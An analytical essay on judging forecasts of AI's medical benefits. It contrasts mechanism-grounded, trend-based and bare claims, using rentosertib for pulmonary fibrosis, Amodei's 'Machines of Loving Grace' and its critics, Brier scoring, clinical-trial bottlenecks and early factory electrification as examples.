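# Separating mechanism-grounded from mechanism-free claims about the benefits of transformative AI

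## What does it mean for a forecast to name a mechanism?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people expect it to bring large benefits, especially in medicine. Some explain the steps by which AI would produce a benefit, some extend a trend or count how often similar hopes came true before, and others only state the outcome. The approach they take affects how early anyone can check a forecast, and it may also affect how often forecasts come true.

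### Two forecasts about one disease

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and stiffens them. It mostly affects older adults, and median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years. The approved drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). That November, he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) presents this remark alongside doctors' objections. Amodei's four examples don't include IPF, but "most diseases" is broad enough to cover it, so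 for illustration the forecast can read: AI will cure IPF by 2036.

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has a different kind of forecast for the same disease. It concerns rentosertib, a drug that the company designed with AI to block an enzyme called TNIK. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gave the company's timetable. Written out as steps, with the biology included, it runs like this:

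1. TNIK helps to drive the scarring.
2. Rentosertib blocks TNIK in patients, at a dose they can tolerate.
3. In a phase III trial (the large, late trial on which regulators rely) 320 patients take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and those on the drug keep more of their lung capacity.
4. The company enrols the last patient by November 2028 and has first results by December 2029.
5. It applies for approval by March 2030 and gets it by September 2030.

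People can check this forecast long before 2030, whereas the forecast of a cure by 2036 includes nothing to count in the meantime. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. The trial needs about twelve new patients a month to finish enrolment on time, and someone could count them next year. The last patient would then complete 52 weeks in November 2029, about a month before the results are due, so almost any delay in recruitment will push back everything after it.

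The two forecasts also differ in ambition. Insilico's forecast is solid partly because it is for an approved drug that beats current treatment, which is a much smaller advance than a cure.

### Mechanisms, pathways and general-purpose technologies

The philosophy of science paper *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. One of the paper's examples is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. If a biologist writes a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage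 produces the next. If the biologist cannot say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there, even if A, B and C are well described.

"Thinking about Mechanisms" attributes the cure of pneumonia to what penicillin does, rather than to the penicillin itself. The forecast "AI will cure idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" names an entity and an outcome, but no activity that connects them.

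A mechanism is something in the world, whereas a causal pathway is a forecaster's ordered list of the steps between a technology and a predicted result, which the forecaster can get wrong. The forecaster also has to stop breaking the steps down at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues observed that biologists stop at whatever level is considered unproblematic in their field. Biologists rarely go down to quantum physics to explain a chemical bond. A forecaster can likewise stop at "the company enrols 320 patients", because hospital staff know how to do that.

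Machamer and colleagues based their account on molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it covers social processes. It clearly covers the enzyme and the drug. Recruitment and approval depend on hospitals, budgets and officials, which behave less regularly than receptors, so a pathway that includes these steps warrants less confidence.

Another term can pass for a mechanism without being one. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the idea into growth theory in a 1995 paper, and many people now apply it to AI. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, listed six marks of such a technology:

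- it develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies;
- it makes many further inventions possible;
- some of those inventions change economic, social and political structures;
- it has no close substitutes;
- it has a wide range of applications;
- it starts out crude.

They deliberately left productivity growth off the list of features that define a general-purpose technology. They argued that growth is a possible consequence, and that a slowdown or surge is inevitable only in the early theoretical models. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore describes its breadth but doesn't name any step towards a particular benefit.

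The label "general-purpose technology" is also hard to apply early. Bekar and colleagues judge that the computer clearly went from not being one in 1950 to being one in 1990, and that its rise came as a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the right potential, but when the paper was written, engineers had not made them efficient enough for wide use.

### Gaps and the words that hide them

Most pathways have gaps. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) places descriptions of mechanisms on a scale from sketches, which give some of the parts and activities but leave gaps, to ideally complete descriptions, which include everything relevant to the phenomenon. Scientists rarely produce a complete description, and Craver thought one would be too unwieldy for prediction anyway. So a forecast does not fail just because it gives a sketch, and it matters more whether readers can see where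 the gaps are.

A filler term hides a gap that a question mark in a diagram would show. Craver's examples, from neuroscience, are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". Each sounds like an activity, but a writer can use it without knowing what the activity is. Craver accepted filler terms that everyone recognises as placeholders, or that a scientist can replace with a known process, as with "coding" in DNA. Filler terms become a problem when people forget that they are provisional, because those people then have "only an illusion of understanding".

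Forecasts about AI often use "accelerate" and "revolutionise" in place of a mechanism. In a letter to investors that Constantin quoted, Anthropic's founders wrote that AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". A reader cannot tell from this what will go faster, or whether that includes the slow parts of medicine.

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, also used the word "accelerate," but he specified which stage he meant. He told reporters that AI helps to accelerate the work before human trials, and that his company's record times for getting from nothing to a candidate drug are 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." For its own drug, Insilico identified TNIK as the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. The stage that AI shortened took roughly 18 months of those nearly eleven years.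 Testing in patients is the bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process, and readers could not have learned this from the word "accelerate" alone.

A pathway with no gaps can still be false. Craver distinguished how-possibly models, which describe how some set of parts might produce an effect, from how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that do produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. How-plausibly models fall between how-possibly and how-actually models, and more or less fit what scientists already know.

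Rentosertib's pathway is in that middle region. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper that presented the drug, notes that earlier proposed drug targets for IPF failed to yield effective treatments in patients. Those targets presumably had plausible pathways too. The evidence for TNIK now goes beyond animals. A phase IIa trial gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in July that forced vital capacity (the volume of air a person can forcibly breathe out) rose by an average of 98.4 ml on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is still thin. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that it split the patients evenly into four groups, which makes about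 18 people in each.

### Three kinds of claim

Forecasts of AI's benefits fall into three kinds, and IPF can supply an example of each.

- A mechanism-grounded claim names a causal pathway whose steps people can each check. The rentosertib timetable is one.
- A mechanism-free claim from data names no pathway and rests on a trend or a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened in comparable past cases. Someone who had never heard of TNIK could look up what share of drugs in phase III trials went on to win approval, and give rentosertib that share as its chance.
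- A bare assertion names no pathway and offers no data. "AI will cure IPF by 2036" is a bare assertion as it stands.

These labels apply to claims, not people, since the same person may assert an outcome in an interview and explain the steps in an essay. They also apply to sceptics' claims. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, answered Amodei that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. By itself, "impossible" gives no more of a mechanism than "relics of the past" does. To ground the claim, a sceptic has to explain which step will take longer than ten years, and why.

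A mechanism-free forecast can still be accurate, so the label is not a criticism. Ptolemy's model predicts where the planets will appear in the sky, though nobody now believes that its circles upon circles explain why they move. A barometer predicts sunny weather without explaining it. Craver used such cases to argue that how well a model predicts and how well it explains can vary independently. A forecaster with a long, steady series of measurements may well predict better than one with a good story about causes.

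Craver still wants the mechanism because an explanation shows why a pattern holds, and so under what conditions it would stop holding. He illustrated this with Daniel Povinelli's work on chimpanzees, who can learn to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When Povinelli put a small trap in the floor of the tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned to push from the side that avoided it. Povinelli then turned the tube over, which put the trap harmlessly on top, and they kept following the rule because they had learned the regularity without understanding its cause.

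Naming a mechanism matters in forecasts about transformative AI because a transformation would change existing conditions, and trends measured under the old conditions may then mislead. But a forecaster can also name the wrong mechanism and become more confident for having one. Only the record of actual forecasts can show which danger is greater.

### Capabilities and effects

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, while an effect forecast predicts what will change in the world because of it. "AI will find a target and design a candidate drug in 18 months" is a capability forecast that has already come true for rentosertib. "Fewer people will die of IPF" is an effect forecast, and nobody knows yet whether it will come true.

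Claims about AI's capabilities and claims about its benefits often appear together. Mion reported Amodei's prediction about curing most diseases alongside the news that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new way of editing genes. The discovery is good evidence about capability, but it can lead to cures only through further steps, from showing that the machine edits human genes safely to getting a treatment to patients. Each of those steps can fail without the AI being any less capable. People can therefore agree entirely about what AI systems will be able to do and still disagree about what benefits will follow.

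### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. Calibration is narrower: a forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the things he or she calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

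Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the probability and o the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

Suppose that ten drugs enter phase III trials and regulators approve five of them. Four invented forecasters gave these probabilities beforehand:

| Forecaster | Probability of approval | Approvals | Calibrated? | Brier score |
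|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the base rate | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Understands the drugs' mechanisms | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Understands them less well than he thinks | 80% for five, 20% for five | 3 of 5, 2 of 5 | No | 0.28 |
| Expects every drug to succeed | 100% for all ten | 5 of 10 | No | 0.50 |

The score of 0.16 is the average squared error of ten forecasts. Eight missed by 0.2, adding 0.04 each, and two missed by 0.8, adding 0.64 each, for a total of 1.6.

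The forecaster who scored 0.28 had some knowledge, since regulators approved more of his favourites than of the rest. He still did worse than the person who knew only the base rate, because 80% was too confident. If he had forecast 60% and 40%, he would have scored 0.24 and done slightly better than that person. Knowledge of a mechanism improves a forecast only if the forecaster also judges how much it should change the probability.

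### Four questions for old forecasts

People who predicted the effects of electricity, computers or the human genome rarely attached probabilities, so a Brier score is usually out of reach. Four plainer questions can stand in for it:

1. What did the forecaster predict, and for when?
2. Which steps did the forecaster name between the technology and the result?
3. What happened?
4. Which step failed?

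Asking which step failed follows the way biologists treat a failed prediction. As Machamer and colleagues described, they first find the fault in the supposed mechanism, then redesign that part or, if they must, abandon the whole mechanism. Suppose that rentosertib has no approval by the end of 2030. Recruitment may have been slow, side effects may have stopped the trial (rare cases of liver toxicity occurred in the phase IIa study), or blocking TNIK may do little for the lungs over a full year. A year without benefit would count heavily against TNIK as a target, while slow recruitment would not be evidence against the biology. If IPF is still incurable in 2036, the bare assertion will offer no way to tell such cases apart.

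The same questions apply to a forecast that comes true. Patients may be cured in a way the forecaster never named, in which case the forecaster was right about the outcome but wrong about the pathway.

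## How do current claims say AI will transform medicine?

Amodei's remark that cancer and Alzheimer's will soon be "relics of the past" is a bare assertion, but he had published a much longer argument two years earlier in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay names steps by which AI would speed up medicine and puts numbers on some of them. His critics have answered with steps of their own, mostly about experiments, clinical trials and money.

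### From expert-level AI to a century of progress

The argument starts from what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can direct people or laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition covers only capabilities, so the essay still has to name the steps to an effect. For medicine, they are roughly these:

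1. Developers build powerful AI, and the clock for the forecast starts.
2. The copies work as biologists. They choose questions, design experiments and have robots or people run them, as well as analysing the data.
3. They make major discoveries at ten or more times the present rate, which Amodei put at about one a year. He had in mind mainly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
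4. Those discoveries lead to treatments.
5. The treatments work so well that they pass through clinical trials quickly.
6. Doctors and patients use them.

Amodei guessed that this would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup.

He gave the most reasons for step 3. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AIs could pursue them at once. He predicted no more than a tenfold speedup because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He was "very skeptical" that anyone could get 100 years of progress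 in one year.

All of this evidence comes from looking back at successes, so it cannot show how many equally gifted people spent their careers on ideas that failed. A discovery also usually looks overdue once someone has made it. The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and Amodei presented it as one.

The pathway has the least detail at step 4. Amodei wrote of the major discoveries that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them". "Follows" is a filler term because it stands in for choosing a target in the body, making a treatment that reaches it and finding out whether the treatment is safe. For CRISPR, these steps took about eleven years, from the 2012 experiments that made it an editing tool to the first approval of a CRISPR therapy in late 2023.

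The arithmetic also depends on this step. Amodei thought the major discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. If they drive exactly half and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its present pace, progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times today's rate. Ten years then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100.

### Trends inside the argument

For some diseases, Amodei relied on a trend instead of the pathway. He noted that cancer death rates had fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which put human scientists on course to eliminate most cancer this century. He thought AI would speed this up and that reductions of 95% or more were possible. A fall of 2% a year, compounded, cuts the death rate by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and takes about 148 years to reach 95%. The trend therefore supports eliminating "most cancer" at the optimistic end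 of his range, and the rest would have to come from treatments that nobody has invented.

Amodei also predicted that the human lifespan would double to 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different task from slowing ageing. He acknowledged the difference in a footnote and said he was looking at the statistical trend anyway. His essay therefore contains both mechanism-grounded and mechanism-free claims.

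The essay was more careful than the remark in the investors' video. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first, and that the goals varied by disease. Amodei expected AI to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's (though existing damage might be very hard to reverse), improve treatment of heart disease and cure most mental illness. The video remark, as transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), groups all four together without any condition.

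The dates have also shifted slightly. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends in computing and capability continued for another year or two. Adding 5 to 10 years gives a range from 2032 to 2038. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 excludes the last years of that range.

### Hassabis and Altman

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", in a clip played on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. On *60 Minutes*, he suggested that this might take a decade or so. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) connects his hopes to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold gives Hassabis a specific first step, because many drugs work by binding to a protein, and a chemist who knows the protein's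 shape can design a molecule to fit it.

According to the AI publication Transformer, AlphaFold did so well because structural biologists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with clean examples, the answer was always a shape, and laboratories already had ways to check it. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, no comparable dataset exists for it, and a treatment could be anything from a pill to a living cell. Hassabis's pathway is therefore detailed up to the drug molecule but much less detailed from there to the patient.

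Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is the electrical power that the computers would draw. Altman didn't describe how AI would use that computing power to find a cure. Transformer put the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by August 2026. Nobody has devoted ten of those gigawatts to cancer, so this doesn't refute Altman, but he didn't explain why ten should be enough.

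Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, shared the company's most concrete example, the story of a man who used ChatGPT while arranging a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. According to Demsas, ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, but didn't make the vaccine. The story makes clear what the AI contributed, although one dog isn't enough to tell whether the treatment worked.

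Demsas thought Amodei was relying on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until it can solve everything. But in the 2024 essay, Amodei expected self-improvement to happen but to matter less than people imagine, because experiments, data and institutions would by then limit the speed of progress.

### What AI can do now, and what patients have received

AI in late 2026 meets part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems. AI systems now do that regularly. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a paper of 2 December in which Anthropic's model Claude settled a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Open-ended research is harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own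 work, and none met its standard for employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Step 2 of Amodei's pathway requires skill at open-ended research, because a biologist has to choose which question to pursue and notice when a result matters.

*Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. This is a judgement about capability, so better models could make it obsolete. Most of the other objections to Amodei would still apply to a perfect model.

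AI has so far done much less for patients than for mathematicians. It already helps radiologists to find breast cancers, but Transformer reported in August 2026 that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market. That month, Amodei wrote on social media that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché which most people thought deceptive, and conceded that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Constantin (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that he wrote this weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing.

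The admission doesn't count against the 2024 forecast, because the forecast's timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives. That also means the forecast hasn't yet been tested on steps 3 to 6.

### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

The fullest reply to these promises is *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), by a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. Javorsky wrote that "a promise without a plan is a lie", and argued that cancer medicine is not held back by a shortage of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed roughly flat. In conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky added that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip.

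If that is right, millions of extra geniuses would mostly wait for the same lab benches. But doubling times are a poor measure of intelligence, because they show how fast findings accumulate, and Amodei's claim is about gifted people who invent new tools. The surplus of scientists is a better argument, but it also doesn't show whether exceptional researchers are in surplus or only researchers in general.

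Javorsky and Amodei also seem to disagree about whether cancer mortality is falling. Javorsky wrote that it has stayed largely flat, and Amodei that death rates have fallen by 2% a year. They may be counting different things, because in a growing and ageing population the number of deaths can hold steady while the risk at any given age falls. The risk at a given age is the better guide to whether medicine is improving, and on that measure Javorsky's claim is too pessimistic for cancer as a whole. It does fit some cancers well, such as the oesophageal cancer that killed Javorsky's father, for which the five-year survival rate rose from 20% to 21.9% in about 14 years.

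Javorsky's list of obstacles is more persuasive than the argument from flat statistics, because each item on it names something that can stop a good idea:

- Biology has no short set of rules from which a computer could work out how a body will respond, so someone has to measure it, and Javorsky put the share of cures in mice that fail in humans at 97%.
- Much of the existing data is poor. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate.
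- A useful drug may not make money. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it, which Javorsky blamed on the poor profits from antibiotics.

Amodei had himself listed similar limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human institutions and physical laws. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Javorsky would rather spend the money on removing the obstacles directly, with better datasets, better models of human tissue and AI tools built for single tasks such as predicting whether a compound is toxic.

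*Will AI solve medicine?*, a Works in Progress podcast episode, has chapters on each stage of getting a drug to patients, in order: discovery, animal models, efficacy, safety, manufacturing and healthcare, funding, and trust. Its guest, Jacob Trefethen, wrote a 2025 blog series on what AI progress means for medical progress. Discovery takes up about 52 minutes of more than four hours. In his section on biology, Amodei said little about manufacturing or who pays for trials. The episode covers both, which shows gaps in his pathway.

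Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, proposed a different obstacle, which is that the world economy is too small to support transformative new medicine. They think AI will do more for health by growing the economy than by designing proteins. They run Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work in general, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. It is still a causal claim, and it implies a different answer from Javorsky's about where AI would help most.

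Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made the most general version of the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *Could AI slow science?* questioned the common-sense view that AI will speed up science as researchers adopt it at every stage. To apply the 2026 paper's argument to medicine, a forecaster would need to say which organisations have to change and how long each will take. People debating clinical trials have gone furthest in doing this.

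### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to show that it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, researchers can show this sooner, and regulators have faster procedures for approving it. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which won approval in nine months. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

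Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that he had treated two separate quantities as one. The first is a drug's chance of success, which is about 10% for drugs entering trials and could rise with better design. The second is how long a trial takes once it has started. Hospitals have to recruit patients, doctors have to follow them, and side effects need time to appear, however confident the designers are. Javorsky made a related point about the COVID vaccines. COVID runs its course in about two weeks, so a trial can soon count who fell ill, whereas chronic diseases take decades.

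The phase III trial of Insilico's drug rentosertib shows how far each of them is right. On the company's timetable it takes about 38 months, 26 to recruit the 320 patients and 12 to treat the last of them. The number of patients that a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect:

patients needed ∝ 1 / (effect size)²

A drug with twice the effect would need a quarter of the patients, or 80. Hospitals recruiting at the same rate could enroll them in under seven months, and the trial would take about 19 months instead of 38. So Amodei is right that stronger drugs can mean much shorter trials. But if regulators want a year of data, the trial would take at least 12 months however well the drug works, and the earlier phases would add to that. Regulators may also reject such a small trial, since 80 patients are too few to reveal rare side effects.

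Teslo's strongest example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and results in these rats predict human responses unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, when by Amodei's reasoning the field should be thriving. Few companies want to pay for the trials, even with good odds of success. Fractures are infrequent, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company must typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

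Teslo also cited a 2015 study of cancer research. Regulators accepted short-term markers of success in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too, so trial length may not explain the whole investment gap. But if trial length explains much of the gap, slow trials also lead companies to try to develop fewer drugs, an effect that Amodei's argument leaves out.

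To make trials a formality, an AI would have to predict with near certainty how a drug will behave in people. That requires a great deal of data from people, which comes from trials. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early trials, and points to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most of them and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator. Trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, according to Teslo's informal interviews with people in the industry.

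By June 2026 Amodei had moved partway towards this position. He still expected larger effects to make trials smaller and cheaper, but he noted that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and warned that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system". He suggested that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, and simulated control groups in place of some patients. Like Teslo and Javorsky, he wants more surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as bone density that stand in for later outcomes such as fractures. Getting regulators to accept bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo blamed scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process more than the science. Amodei's pathway now includes a political step that AI companies don't control.

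### Measured speed-ups

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, tried to measure what the others had guessed. They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result, and classed eight as cognitive and one, running the experiment, as physical. They then searched work published up to March 2025 and collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

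Most of the speedups were either below threefold or very high. At the low end, programmers using an AI assistant finished 2.2 times faster. At the high end, an AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours, and a robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low group to choose a twofold speedup for the AI of that time. For future AI that does expert research with little supervision, they used 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for cognitive ones.

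The high figures describe single tasks under good conditions, and much of the gain can disappear over a whole project. A company that runs an automated laboratory claimed to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but by its own account the time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one year.

Hebenstreit and colleagues built this problem into a formula:

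total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including 3 spent waiting for cells or animals. If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, the project takes 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months, a 1.8-fold gain. At the highest factors, 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work, it takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and five-sixths of the remaining time is waiting. That result therefore depends mostly on their assumption of three months of waiting. If 9 of the 12 physical months were waiting, the project would take 24/100 + 3/25 + 9 = 9.4 months at the same factors, a 3.8-fold gain.

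The tenfold result matches Amodei's figure, but it applies to a project that ends in a published paper, with no treatment to test or approve. On the other hand, Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulations will replace slow experiments, which is one of the things Amodei is counting on.

They also surveyed eight senior researchers who had led studies in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Asked about their own projects, which had lasted 72 months on average, the researchers doubted the highest factors:

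- All seven who answered thought a hundredfold gain in designing experiments was too high.
- Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight about a 25-fold gain in running experiments.
- Half found a hundredfold gain in writing manuscripts plausible, as did four of seven for ethics approval.
- All eight thought that the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools would limit progress, and six called this a major or crucial limit.

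One researcher said that taking blood from 200 people takes "a definite time". Eight people are too few to settle anything, and scientists may underrate how much of their own thinking a machine could do. Their doubts are still relevant to Amodei's step 3, because he expects the largest gains in hypotheses and experimental design.

### One slow stage limits the total

The same formula works for drugs. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for testing and approval, and 10 of every 100 candidates entering trials succeed. The table shows the effect of several improvements on these invented but realistic figures.

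| What improves | Years per drug | Speed-up | Successes per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Discovery is 25 times faster | 0.12 + 7 = 7.12 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Testing and approval take half as long | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Both of these | 0.12 + 3.5 = 3.62 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Twice as many candidates succeed | 10 | 1.0 | 20 |

Making discovery 25 times faster saves slightly less time than halving the other seven years. Making it instantaneous would save little more, since those seven years would remain. This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds however intelligent the AI is.

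The last row contains Amodei's strongest point. If AI doubles the share of drug candidates that succeed, the same number of trials will bring twice as many drugs to patients, even if no trial runs faster. Critics who look only at how long a drug takes to develop will miss this gain. The gain is limited, because a success rate of 10% can rise at most tenfold. AI could raise output further by supplying more candidates, but testing each one requires patients, hospitals and money, and Teslo expects the difficulty to be in securing these.

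Trial length also limits how often researchers can learn from their mistakes. Amodei's forecast allows for "a few tries" at each problem. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and a drug still needs seven or eight years in the pipeline, the first drugs it designs will reach patients in 2035 or 2036. That leaves no time for a second full attempt before 2038, the latest date he gives. If the pipeline takes one year, there is time for several attempts.

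Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduced such disputes to three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Amodei and his critics both name mechanisms and largely agree on the steps, but they disagree about the size of each one, above all about how far trials can shrink and how many more drugs will succeed.

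## How accurate were forecasts about electricity?

Nobody can yet check how long each step from AI to a cure will take, but historians know what happened with electricity. American factories switched from steam to electric motors between about 1880 and 1930, and engineers argued in public about what the change would bring. Other people expected electricity to transform medicine or revive small craft shops, but their reasoning had larger gaps than the engineers' reasoning.

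### A count of old predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects with the outcomes. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. That count is generous because it includes predictions that were still unfinished.

Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular field. People who predicted that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than people who predicted change.

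Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Simple arithmetic could explain some of this gap. Suppose a new machine has a 60% chance of working as predicted and, if it works, a 50% chance of producing the predicted effect. The forecast about the effect then has only a 30% chance of coming true. Wise's result is a good reason to judge capability forecasts and effect forecasts separately, but it doesn't show how much to discount effect forecasts, because a statistically significant gap can still be small.

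These comparisons don't show whether forecasters who named a causal pathway did better than those who didn't. They also depend on someone deciding, decades later, whether a loosely worded prediction came true. Factory electrification is only one case, but engineers described it in enough detail for a reader to compare the steps they described with what happened.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

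In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes made for the belts.

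Manufacturers probably began to use electric motors in 1883. At first they just replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting. A manager could stop one department while the others kept running. Architects also gained some freedom. In 1897 a company in Connecticut built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with a single line of shafts.

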